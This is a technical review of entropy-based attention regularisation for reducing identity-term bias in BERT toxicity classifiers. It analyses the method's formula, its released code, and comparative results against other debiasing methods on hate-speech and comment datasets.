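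Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Should We Attend More or Less?*. They argue that if the few words a token attends to contain no stereotypes, wider attention may expose the model to more bias.

Some narrow attention is also useful. In "you are not stupid", the token "stupid" needs information from "not", but EAR rewards it for attending to "you" and "are" as much as to "not". The reward therefore has to be weak enough for the classification loss to preserve the focus on words like "not".

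### Measuring how widely a token attends

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. A token's attention weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the same formula applies to them. For token $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

If token $i$ gives all its attention to one token, $H_i$ is 0. If it divides its attention equally among all $n$ tokens, $H_i$ reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, which is 2.996 for 20 tokens. A token that gives half its attention to one token and shares the rest equally among the other 19 has an entropy of 2.165. Raising $e$ to that power gives 8.7, so its attention is about as spread out as an equal division among nine tokens.

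The maximum attention entropy rises with the length of the text, from 1.609 for 5 tokens to 4.605 for 100, so a low entropy can simply mean that the text is short.

### From attention weights to the loss

EAR turns the attention weights of a text into a single number in five steps:

1. In each layer $l$, it averages the weights from token $i$ to token $j$ over the $K$ heads (12 in standard BERT).

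2. It applies a softmax to these averages, although they already sum to 1.

3. It calculates the entropy of the result for each token.

4. It averages the entropies of all the tokens in the layer, leaving out the padding that makes texts in a batch equally long.

5. It adds up the layer averages, multiplies the sum by a strength $\alpha$ and subtracts the product from the classification loss.

In symbols,

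$$\bar a^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K} a^{\,l,h}_{ij}, \qquad b^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\bar a^{\,l}_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(\bar a^{\,l}_{im})}, \qquad H^{l} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} b^{\,l}_{ij}\ln b^{\,l}_{ij}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \alpha \sum_{l} H^{l}$$

Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ favours higher entropy. EAR adds no parameters and requires no extra work after training.

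Averaging the heads first lets a model score well on entropy even when every head attends narrowly. If each of 12 heads gives all its attention to a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but their average gives one twelfth of the attention to each of the 12 tokens. The ordinary entropy of that average is 2.485, or 83% of the maximum for a 20-token text.

Averaging over tokens also weakens the effect on CLS, the token whose final vector is the input to the classification layer. In a text of 20 tokens, the attention of CLS makes up only a twentieth of each layer's average, the same share as the attention of "the" or the full stop.

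### What the second softmax does

Zayed and colleagues follow the same procedure and say the second softmax turns the values into a probability distribution. But an average of attention weights is already a probability distribution. The second softmax makes it much flatter, because its inputs are weights between 0 and 1, and inputs that differ by less than 1 give similar probabilities.

If a token in a 20-token text gives all its attention to one other token, the second softmax gives the favoured token a weight of $e/(e+19) = 0.125$ and each of the others 0.046. The entropy of these weights is 2.953, compared with 2.996 when the token spreads its attention evenly. The measure that EAR rewards can therefore vary by only 0.043, while ordinary entropy ranges from 0 to 2.996.

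Training responds to how fast the entropy changes, and this rate also shrinks. The next table is based on the assumptions that all heads attend in the same way, the favoured token gets the stated share of attention, and the other 19 tokens split the rest equally. The two "push" columns show the increase in entropy per unit reduction in the favoured token's score, which is the query-key product that goes into the first softmax. These figures are calculated from the formula; Attanasio and colleagues did not report them.

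| Attention on the favoured token | Ordinary entropy | Entropy after second softmax | Push, ordinary entropy | Push, after second softmax | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (even) | 2.996 | 2.996 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 25% | 2.771 | 2.995 | 0.346 | 0.0024 | 145 |
| 50% | 2.165 | 2.989 | 0.736 | 0.0090 | 82 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 2.963 | 0.463 | 0.0086 | 54 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.953 | 0 | 0 | – |

When a token puts half its attention on one other token, the second softmax makes the push towards wider attention 82 times weaker. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 then has the same effect on that token as an $\alpha$ of about 0.0001 with ordinary entropy. No single conversion factor works for every token, because the ratio changes with the share of attention and the length of the text. In a text of 100 tokens, the push at the same 50% share is 573 times weaker.

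With an $\alpha$ of 0.01 and 12 layers, widening attention from its narrowest to its widest would lower the loss on a 20-token text by 0.005, or by 0.36 with ordinary entropy. In the earlier example in which 60% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, treating the word as evidence lowered the loss by 0.75 on each of those comments. EAR's largest possible reward for wider attention on such a comment is tiny by comparison, but EAR rewards wider attention on every comment, and only a small share of comments contain any given identity word.

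The reward may matter more late in training. A network that fits nearly all its training examples gets almost no gradient from the classification loss, so EAR's gradient makes up a larger part of the total. AdamW, a common optimiser for BERT, divides each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients, which can turn a small but steady gradient into a noticeable change. This could explain how such a weak term affects the model at all, but confirming it would take an experiment, such as training the same model with and without the second softmax over a range of $\alpha$ values.

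Removing the second softmax without changing $\alpha$ would make the regulariser tens or hundreds of times stronger. A developer who wants to use ordinary entropy should retune $\alpha$ on validation data, starting from about 0.0001.

### The released code and the FairLangProc package

Attanasio and colleagues released their code in 2022. Its instructions, reproduced in the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms as *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* (2022), set $\alpha$ to 0.01. A function computes the negative entropy from the model's attention weights, and the developer multiplies it by 0.01 and adds it to the loss. This matches the formula, because adding negative entropy is the same as subtracting entropy.

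The short example in the instructions will not run as printed because it loads BERT without a classification layer and supplies no label, so there is no classification loss to add the entropy term to. The training scripts start from the standard uncased BERT for English and from an Italian BERT for Italian. They train each model with ten random seeds and save the best and last versions from every run. An optional setting adjusts the loss when one label is much more common than the other.

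The released code was last changed in May 2022, and its instructions specify Python 3.8. FairLangProc, a Python package of fairness methods for language models, includes a newer implementation. Its EAR function lists the 2022 code as its source and follows the five steps above, including the second softmax. It sums over layers, then averages over the texts in the batch. Its default $\alpha$ is also 0.01.

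The package's documentation, FairLangProc's *In-processing*, gives the formula as the negative sum of each layer's entropy and omits the second softmax. Implementing this formula with the default $\alpha$ would give a much stronger regulariser than the package's own, by a factor of 82 in the 50% case above.

An attention weight can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The second softmax prevents this problem by making every weight positive. A version without it needs to treat $0 \ln 0$ as 0.

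The constant part of the entropy can also mislead a developer who watches the loss. For a 20-token text, the term that EAR adds is between −0.354 and −0.359, whatever the attention pattern. The package includes this term whenever the data have labels, during evaluation as well as training. A model trained with EAR will therefore have a validation loss about 0.36 lower than an otherwise identical model trained without it, even if both make the same predictions. To compare them, a developer needs the classification loss alone or a measure such as accuracy.

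Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) tested the methods in the *FairLangProc* package on BERT. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on each of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding. They then used WEAT, the embedding test on which SEAT is based, to measure whether the model associated men with maths and women with the arts. A positive score indicates the stereotypical association and a negative score indicates the reverse. The table adds two averages calculated from their published scores.

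| | BERT | BERT with EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Average GLUE score | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Average GLUE score without WNLI | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| Average WEAT score | 0.244 | 0.049 |
| Average size of WEAT score, ignoring the sign | 0.244 | 0.247 |

EAR seems to improve both performance and fairness in the published averages, but the performance gain comes entirely from WNLI, a task about ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy rose from 38.0% to 53.5%. These percentages fit a validation set of 71 examples, with the EAR model getting 11 more right. The average over the other tasks fell slightly. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call EAR a very appealing option for people concerned about gender bias.

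The lower WEAT average is also misleading, because scores in opposite directions cancelled out. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the score went from 0.098 to −0.762, a strong association of women with maths. On film-review sentiment, it rose from 0.149 to 0.349, a stronger stereotype. In absolute value, the associations were as large with EAR as without it. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept that needs more random starts and a more thorough search for good settings. It did not involve toxicity, so it provides little evidence either way about a toxicity classifier.

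### Results on hate speech datasets

Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR on two datasets of posts labelled for misogyny, one in English and one in Italian, and on the English part of MLMA (Multilingual and Multi-Aspect), a hate speech dataset. They averaged results over ten seeds and also compared EAR with SOC, an earlier method that reduces the influence of listed identity words. They concluded that EAR matched or exceeded the best existing methods on both classification and bias.

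The bias tests of EAR used template sentences filled with identity terms. The average subgroup AUC over these terms can rise without the model treating them more equally. For example, if a model has an AUC of 60% for one term and 80% for another, and training raises both by 10 points, the average rises from 70% to 80% but the gap stays at 20 points. After training with EAR, such a gain could come from wider attention making the identity words less decisive, or from the model getting better at classifying short template sentences in general. Telling these explanations apart requires the scores for each term, or false positive rates on real posts that mention each group. Wang and colleagues later tested attention-entropy regularisation on real comments.

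### Better ranking, worse decisions

Even if a debiasing method improves a model's ranking, the model's decisions can get worse. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 depends on which side of the threshold each score falls. Weighted F1 calculates F1 separately for hateful and harmless texts, then averages the two in proportion to the number of texts in each class. The following invented example has four hateful and four harmless sentences about one group, and a threshold of 0.5:

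| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of hateful sentences | 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Scores of harmless sentences | 0.30, 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.75, 0.92 |
| Correctly ordered pairs | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| AUC | 69% | 75% |
| Hateful sentences caught | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Weighted F1 | 62% | 33% |

After the change, the model ranks the sentences slightly better but flags all of them. If the threshold were raised to 0.68, the model would still flag all four hateful sentences but only two of the harmless ones, and weighted F1 would be 73%.

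Scores can end up this high when most of the training posts are hateful. If 88% of them are, the best estimate for any post, without other evidence, is an 88% probability that it is hateful. A threshold of 0.5 is then far too low for a bias test in which half of the template sentences are harmless. On a set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, labelling everything hateful gives a weighted F1 of 33.3%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

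Labelling everything harmless would also give an F1 of 33.3%, so a low F1 alone does not show whether the errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. False positives are more likely from a model trained on mostly hateful posts. A site that used such a model at a threshold of 0.5 could remove many harmless posts about the groups that debiasing is meant to help.

Correcting for the different share of hateful texts would be a sensible first step. If the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data, and if hateful and harmless templates resembled hateful and harmless posts, the right threshold for the templates would be 0.88. Templates differ from real posts in other ways, so a developer should choose the threshold using texts like those the model will classify. The released code's option for unbalanced labels addresses the same problem during training.

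The imbalance also makes it easy to overrate results on real posts from the same source. If 88% of the test posts are hateful, a program that labels every post hateful has a precision of 88% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 for the hateful class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.88 \times 1}{0.88 + 1} = 93.6\%$$

A classifier with a seemingly excellent test F1 of 93% for hateful posts would do no better than this program. The program's weighted F1 is lower, at 82.4%, because its F1 on harmless posts is zero. The unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores is the most informative of the three measures, since the program would score only 46.8% on it.

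### Finding words the model may have memorised

The same entropy calculation can help developers look for words that cause bias. Attanasio and colleagues propose measuring how widely each term attends in a trained model and listing the terms with the lowest entropy. If narrow attention is a sign of memorisation, these are the words the model is most likely to have overfitted to. The released code includes a notebook for this.

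Such a list can contain words that nobody thought to include in a swap test, like a place name or hashtag that occurs mostly in hateful posts. This also helps developers who prefer causal debiasing, which needs word lists. They could use entropy to extract candidates, decide which should not affect the label, and then swap or mask those.

Attanasio and colleagues caution against treating the list of extracted terms as complete. According to the instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the list depends on the task, the corpus, the frequency of each term and the model. It can miss words that need attention and include harmless ones. The researchers discourage building models based solely on these terms and recommend the list as a starting point for finding errors.

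Text length is another source of error. A token that spreads its attention evenly across a 5-token text has an entropy of 1.609, which is lower than the 2.165 of a token that gives half its attention to one word in a 20-token text, even though the first token's attention is as wide as possible. The second softmax makes this worse because it confines every token's entropy to between 1.500 and 1.609 in a 5-token text, and to between 2.953 and 2.996 in a 20-token text. A ranking based on these raw values would mostly pick out words that appear in short texts. Developers should therefore use ordinary entropy and compare terms from texts of similar length.

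FairLangProc cannot produce the list without a change to its code. Its EAR function has an option to collect each token's entropy, but returns only the overall average.

Attention entropy measures how widely a word's own token spreads its attention, so a low value doesn't show how much the word changes the prediction. To check a candidate, a developer can remove or replace it in a few dozen harmless texts and record how much the score changes. Repeating the extraction with several seeds would also help, since a term listed for only one of ten models is more likely to be there by chance.

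## Whether flatter attention reduces an identity word's influence

EAR can reduce bias only if spreading attention more evenly makes identity words count for less in the prediction. The self-attention formula shows when this would happen. Suppose someone replaces "gay" with "straight" at position $j$ of a comment, and the attention weights stay the same. One head's output for token $i$ then changes by

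$$\Delta o_i = a_{ij}\,(v_{\text{gay}} - v_{\text{straight}})$$

In a 20-token comment, lowering the weight $a_{ij}$ from 0.50 to the uniform value of 0.05 makes this change ten times smaller, provided the value vectors stay the same. But fine-tuning adjusts the value vectors and all the later layers along with the attention weights, so the network can still learn to treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity if that lowers the classification loss.

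The shortcut doesn't even need attention, since Dixon and colleagues found it in convolutional networks.

### Routes around flat attention

A large value vector can make up for a low attention weight. A weight of 0.05 on a vector of size 10 contributes as much as a weight of 0.50 on a vector of size 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these sizes in pretrained BERT, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Within a head, the sizes typically varied by about 22% around their average, far too little to offset a tenfold cut in attention. In the most variable head, however, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

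Rarer words tended to have larger vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). "Muslim" is much rarer than "the", so "Muslim" probably contributes more even when both get the same attention.

Flatter attention can also increase an identity word's contribution. BERT often gives large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens have small vectors, which supports the idea that a head attends to them when it has nothing useful to collect. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the separator in a 20-token text and divides the rest equally, so that each other token gets about 0.5%. Flattening the attention completely would raise an identity word's share to 5%, and EAR rewards this change.

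Residual connections give an identity word another way to influence the classification, because they let the token for "gay" keep its meaning through all 12 layers. The CLS token has to collect that information through attention, but it can do so in any layer, and its own residual connection preserves it. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) included these connections in its analysis and found that mixing between tokens affects the vectors less than researchers had assumed.

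Even if flat attention leaves only a small trace of "gay" in the CLS vector, the feed-forward network in each layer can learn to amplify that trace into a strong signal of toxicity. The entropy reward does not apply to this step.

Flat attention also spreads information about the identity word through the text. If every token gives 5% of its attention to "gay" in the first layer, every token then carries some information about that word. A later layer can get that information from "the" or "went" without attending to "gay".

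The entropy reward also weakens attention to words that should decide the label, such as "not" in "you are not stupid". Suppose the attention weights on "gay" and "idiot", in separate 20-token comments, each fall from 0.50 to 0.05. Both words then contribute a tenth as much as before, so the influence of "gay" relative to "idiot" is unchanged. Only the classification loss can restore attention to "idiot", and it will also restore attention to "gay" if doing so still lowers the loss on the training data.

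### Attention as an explanation and as a training target

Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, that is, whether the words with high weights are the ones that produced the prediction. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. EAR depends instead on whether lowering a word's weight during training reduces the word's influence after the rest of the network has adapted.

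In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in sequence. They compared each word's attention with how strongly the prediction responded to small changes in that word. Across seven text classification datasets, the average rank correlation between the two was from 0.08 to 0.47. In simpler networks that did not mix the words before applying attention, it was from 0.65 to 0.81. They also found that very different attention weights often gave almost the same prediction.

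This is a problem for EAR because it means attention can change a great deal without changing the output. The exception was a set of hospital records in which a few words strongly indicated diabetes. There, changing the attention did change the predictions for patients with the disease. A toxicity classifier that relies heavily on the word "gay" may be closer to this case.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights one text at a time while leaving the rest of the network fixed, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to imitate an ordinary model's predictions with different attention weights. This worked on several datasets, but the new weights were usually less informative. They were tested by using them to weight the words in a simple network that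 read each word separately. On long film reviews, this network's F1 was 0.70 with the new weights, compared with 0.91 with the ordinary model's weights and 0.86 with equal weights.

Learned attention therefore does contain information about which words matter. But networks can manage without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks whose attention was always perfectly flat:

| Task | F1, learned attention | F1, flat attention |
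|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |

The networks with flat attention must still have responded to the decisive words in most texts, or their scores would have been much lower. Scores fell most on the hospital records, which average 1,858 tokens. Completely flat attention might lower BERT's scores more, because BERT uses attention to pass information between words, whereas these recurrent networks do that before applying attention.

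The closest parallel to EAR is *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which changed attention during training and included BERT. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. A training penalty cut CLS's average attention to gender words from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy stayed at 97.2%, compared with 95.0% for a model trained without those words. In a second task, where pronouns determined the label, BERT was 99.9% accurate with almost no attention to them and 72.8% accurate when they were missing.

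The models were still using the words. In a simple network, the vectors for gender words grew larger, which offset the lost attention. In a recurrent network, neighbouring words carried the information, and accuracy remained above 99% even after the researchers set the attention to gender words to zero. EAR also leaves these two routes open, among others.

Pruthi and colleagues selected models that had kept their accuracy, so their results show that a network can satisfy an attention penalty and still use the penalised words, but not how often this happens. But their penalty targeted specific words, while EAR applies only a weak, general reward for flatter attention, which puts even less pressure on the network to stop using an identity word.

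### Flattening and sharpening attention after training

Zayed and colleagues tested the effect of attention width more directly by changing it in models that had already been trained. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 16,000 tweets labelled for sexism, 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and Jigsaw's 1.8 million comments. Then they multiplied the scores inside every attention softmax by a number $\beta$:

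$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\beta\, q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

A $\beta$ below 1 flattens attention, and a $\beta$ above 1 sharpens it. If half of a token's attention is on one word in a 20-token text and the rest is spread equally over the other 19 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.5 lowers that word's share to 19%, and a $\beta$ of 4 raises it to 99.99%.

To measure bias, they swapped the gender words in template sentences and compared the share of sentences flagged before and after. Demographic parity is 1 minus the difference between the two shares, so 1 is the ideal. They tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the best parity that cost less than 3% of AUC on validation data. The last two columns give the percentage change in parity, averaged over five runs, with one standard deviation:

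| Dataset | Model | Best $\beta$ | Attention | Rescaling after training | Training with EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | 0.5 | Flatter | +1.87 ± 0.86 | −3.30 ± 2.68 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | 4 | Sharper | +0.94 ± 0.68 | −0.19 ± 1.03 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 0.3 | Flatter | +2.72 ± 0.73 | −1.46 ± 1.04 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 9 | Sharper | +2.32 ± 0.77 | +0.27 ± 0.37 |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 0.4 | Flatter | +2.28 ± 0.17 | −0.08 ± 0.49 |
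| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 0.5 | Flatter | +0.60 ± 0.64 | −0.41 ± 0.93 |

Flatter attention worked best for BERT on all three datasets, which supports the idea behind EAR. But RoBERTa did best with much sharper attention on two of them, so flatter attention is not always fairer.

EAR itself gave no clear improvement in any of the six cases, although Zayed and colleagues searched a wider range of $\alpha$ than Attanasio and colleagues had. When Zayed and colleagues also rescaled the attention of models already trained with EAR, the best values of $\beta$ were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 for BERT and 4, 10 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, almost the same as without EAR. If EAR had flattened attention substantially, BERT should have needed less flattening afterwards. The second softmax makes the entropy reward very weak, which may be why EAR didn't flatten attention substantially.

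Rescaling can improve demographic parity simply by lowering the model's scores, since a model that flags nothing has perfect parity. The limit on AUC loss does not rule this out. On the Jigsaw data, parity improved on toxic templates but not on harmless ones, so those results give no evidence that rescaling made false positives more equal between genders.

### Where other debiasing methods change a model

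Causal mediation analysis can show which parts of a network carry a word's influence. Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used it in *What Changed?* to study gender in GPT-2, a small text-generating model. They gave the model a prompt such as "The engineer said that" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. Then they replaced "engineer" with "woman" and measured the change, which is called the total effect.

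To measure the indirect effect through one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, they gave that component the value it would have had with "woman" and kept the rest of the network as it was with "engineer". If the probability of "she" rises sharply, the component carries much of the influence.

The neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the first two layers, including the word embeddings, and these also changed most after debiasing or fine-tuning. The most influential attention heads were in the first layer of ordinary GPT-2, in later layers after counterfactual data augmentation, and near the end of the network after fine-tuning on toxic comments.

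If BERT's identity associations also start in its earliest layers, flattening attention in later layers would leave their source in place. But Jeoung and Diesner did not test attention entropy, and their mediation results cover only GPT-2 and gender. Their mediation method could be applied to a BERT model trained with EAR.

They also found that dropout can reduce a measured bias, although it has nothing to do with identity. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, usually to prevent overfitting. The total effect was 2.87 in ordinary GPT-2, 2.05 after counterfactual data augmentation and 1.86 after stronger dropout. A fall in bias after training with EAR could likewise result from general regularisation.

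### Why equal attention does not mean equal predictions

Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, tested a stricter condition than flat attention. Their method, counterfactual attention regularisation, penalises a model if its attention to a sensitive feature changes when the feature's value changes. They applied it to tabular data, with features such as a customer's age or a company's credit score.

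They compared a standard transformer with one they had redesigned. The figures show how far predictions on test data moved when they changed the sensitive feature, before and after adding the penalty:

| Prediction task | Standard transformer | Redesigned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 0.080 → 0.065 | 0.073 → 0.000 |
| Income | 0.136 → 0.115 | 0.101 → 0.000 |
| Insurance claims | 187 → 56 | 93 → 0 |

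The standard transformer still used the sensitive feature because it computes keys and values with separate matrices. It can make the keys for two age groups alike, so that both get the same attention weight in the formula for $\Delta o_i$, while the difference between their value vectors remains nonzero.

The redesigned model represents each feature by a single number, which serves as query, key and value. Making attention equal across age groups therefore also pushes the groups' values together. Dong and Quan also removed the residual connection around attention. Restoring it improved accuracy but largely cancelled the penalty's effect, because information about the sensitive feature could bypass attention again.

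A weight on position $j$ is a weight on feature $j$ only in the first layer. That layer's output at each position is a mixture of all the features, so a weight on position $j$ in the next layer no longer refers to one feature. When Dong and Quan penalised attention in the last layer, they found equal predictions hard to achieve in models with more than two layers. Penalising attention in the first layer worked in models with three and five layers, but only with the redesigned architecture.

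EAR rewards entropy in all 12 layers of BERT, and in 11 of them the attention is over mixtures of words. Dong and Quan's redesign would not be a practical remedy for text because a single number can't represent a word's meaning.

### An experiment to separate influence from regularisation

A useful test of EAR would have to show that identity words lose influence, that they lose more of it than other words do, and that wider attention is the cause. A researcher could fine-tune five versions of BERT on the same toxicity data, with ten random seeds each:

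| Version | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Gives the identity word's normal influence |
| Reward for high entropy | Tests the method itself |
| Reward for low entropy | Shows whether the direction matters |
| Stronger dropout | Shows the effect of general regularisation |
| Attention fixed at equal weights | Shows the most that flattening could achieve |

The researcher would set the dropout strength so that this version has the same validation AUC as the one with the high-entropy reward. Otherwise, a difference in bias might only reflect a difference in accuracy. The entropy reward should use ordinary entropy, without the second softmax, and the researcher should check that attention became wider. In Zayed and colleagues' set-up, one model took about 12 hours to train on the Wikipedia comments, so 50 models would take about 600 hours on a single graphics processor.

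To measure an identity word's influence, the researcher would replace it in real comments and record the change in the log-odds of toxicity, using only replacements that people agree do not change the label. This captures the word's effect through every path in the network. For the same purpose, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends input saliency methods, which estimate each input word's effect on the prediction, over attention weights. The researcher would also replace insults with neutral words, and ordinary words with others of similar frequency.

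Suppose an identity word raises the log-odds by 1.2 in the ordinary model and an insult raises them by 3.0. If the entropy reward lowers these effects to 0.8 and 2.0, both have fallen by a third, and the model has only become less sensitive to words in general. If they fall to 0.4 and 2.9, the reward has mainly reduced the identity word's influence. If dropout produced the same pattern, wider attention would not be necessary for that reduction.

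Two further checks would show whether attention is responsible. In the first, the researcher runs a comment with "gay" and the same comment with "straight", then repeats the "straight" run with the attention weights from the "gay" run. The change in the prediction shows how much of the word's influence passes through the weights. The second check swaps the value vectors instead and shows how much passes through them. Both words must be single tokens so that the positions match.

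In the second check, the researcher uses $\beta$ to sharpen the attention of the model trained for high entropy until it is as narrow as the ordinary model's. If wide attention was reducing the identity word's influence, that influence should rise again. If it stays low, the training must have reduced it in some other way.

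## What side-by-side tests found

In the main experiment that compares the two methods directly, neither attention-entropy regularisation nor causal debiasing consistently reduced group bias. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the same comments with each method and with four simpler ones. Only counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reliably made the classifiers respond less to a swapped identity term, but it widened the gaps in error rates between comments about Black people and those about white people.

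### Six methods on the same comments

The comments come from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each comment mentions one group: Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs because a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. Their Civil Comments test sets have 2,000 comments per group for race and gender, and 1,000 for religion. The Jigsaw test sets are smaller, with 400 per group for race, 800 for gender and 200 for religion.

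Two of the four simpler methods change the mix of training comments. Group balance evens out the number of comments about each group, and group-class balance also evens out the share that is toxic. The other two methods are CDA and stronger dropout.

For each method, the researchers trained separate classifiers for race, gender and religion, and another on all three together. With two models and two datasets, this gives eight settings for comparing a method with ordinary fine-tuning.

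The table shows results for BERT on Civil Comments, trained on one kind of bias at a time. Accuracy is a percentage. The other measures are in percentage points, and lower is fairer. The gaps for religion cover three groups, so they can't be compared with those for the other two kinds of bias.

| Measure | Ordinary | Group balance | Group-class balance | CDA | Dropout | Attention entropy | Causal debiasing |
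|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: race | 78.38 | 79.25 | 78.00 | 76.83 | 78.53 | 79.15 | 78.80 |
| Accuracy: gender | 88.05 | 87.25 | 87.02 | 86.70 | 88.20 | 87.67 | 86.17 |
| Accuracy: religion | 85.93 | 86.83 | 85.77 | 84.83 | 85.03 | 84.93 | 86.40 |
| False positive gap: race | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 5.88 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.90 |
| False positive gap: gender | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
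| False positive gap: religion | 5.77 | 11.53 | 3.09 | 5.67 | 5.93 | 4.99 | 8.82 |
| False negative gap: race | 10.04 | 10.46 | 10.63 | 18.45 | 10.82 | 11.71 | 7.98 |
| False negative gap: gender | 11.98 | 5.38 | 7.26 | 7.57 | 3.50 | 7.11 | 10.67 |
| False negative gap: religion | 30.90 | 30.31 | 33.14 | 24.12 | 27.16 | 26.52 | 30.46 |
| Individual unfairness: race | 3.17 | 3.79 | 4.43 | 0.50 | 3.43 | 2.95 | 3.83 |
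| Individual unfairness: gender | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Individual unfairness: religion | 1.27 | 2.01 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 2.10 |

Attention entropy changed little. Individual unfairness fell slightly for race, stayed the same for gender and rose for religion. The method's best result was a drop in the gender gap in false negatives, from 11.98 to 7.11 points. But dropout cut the same gap to 3.50 points, so wider attention may not have contributed to the drop.

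Causal debiasing lowered individual unfairness for gender but raised it for race and religion. It also reduced the race gap in accuracy from 2.05 points to zero. In the other three Civil Comments settings, the gap stayed between 2.2 and 3.4 points.

CDA cut individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50, by far the largest improvement on that measure, but the race gap in false negatives rose from 10.04 to 18.45 points. Across eight settings and three kinds of bias, CDA lowered individual unfairness in all 24 comparisons. However, it raised the race gap in false positives in all eight settings and the race gap in false negatives in seven.

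After CDA, the classifier pays less attention to race but treats the two groups less equally, possibly because the race words had been making up for some other difference. For example, if abuse of one group tends to be less explicit, a classifier that treats the group's name as a sign of toxicity will catch some of this abuse, and will miss it once CDA removes that cue. The published gaps are unsigned, so they don't show which group was worse off.

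### Opposite results on similar comments

The next table shows how often each method lowered individual unfairness, out of four settings for each dataset and kind of bias. Ties at two decimal places do not count as improvements.

| Method | Civil Comments: race | Civil Comments: gender | Civil Comments: religion | Jigsaw: race | Jigsaw: gender | Jigsaw: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
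| Group-class balance | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| CDA | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dropout | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Causal debiasing | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Causal debiasing helped with gender bias in every Civil Comments setting but in no Jigsaw setting. It helped with religious bias in one Civil Comments setting and all four Jigsaw settings. Wang and colleagues report that attention entropy lowered individual unfairness in 50% of the Jigsaw cases and 16.67% of the Civil Comments cases. The Civil Comments figure is 2 of 12 cases, and one of those is a tie.

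They take these reversals as a reason to test debiasing methods on several datasets. However, the two datasets are closely related, because Jigsaw's comments also come from the Civil Comments platform. The samples differ (untreated BERT is 7 points more accurate on Jigsaw's race comments), but both come from the same kind of news site. A method whose effect reverses between two such samples may have no stable effect.

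The Jigsaw results for religion are especially suspicious. Across the six methods, individual unfairness fell in 23 of 24 comparisons, even with dropout, which has no connection to religion. All six methods share the same four untreated classifiers as their baseline. If those four were unusually unfair by chance, every method would appear to reduce unfairness.

### How much could be chance

With 2,000 comments per group and an accuracy of 78.4%, the standard error of the race gap in accuracy is

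$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.784 \times 0.216}{2000}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. Even if a classifier were equally accurate for both groups, its measured gap could easily be as large as 2.6 points, and it would average about 1 point because the published gaps ignore the sign. Untreated BERT's gap of 2.05 points is therefore compatible with no gap.

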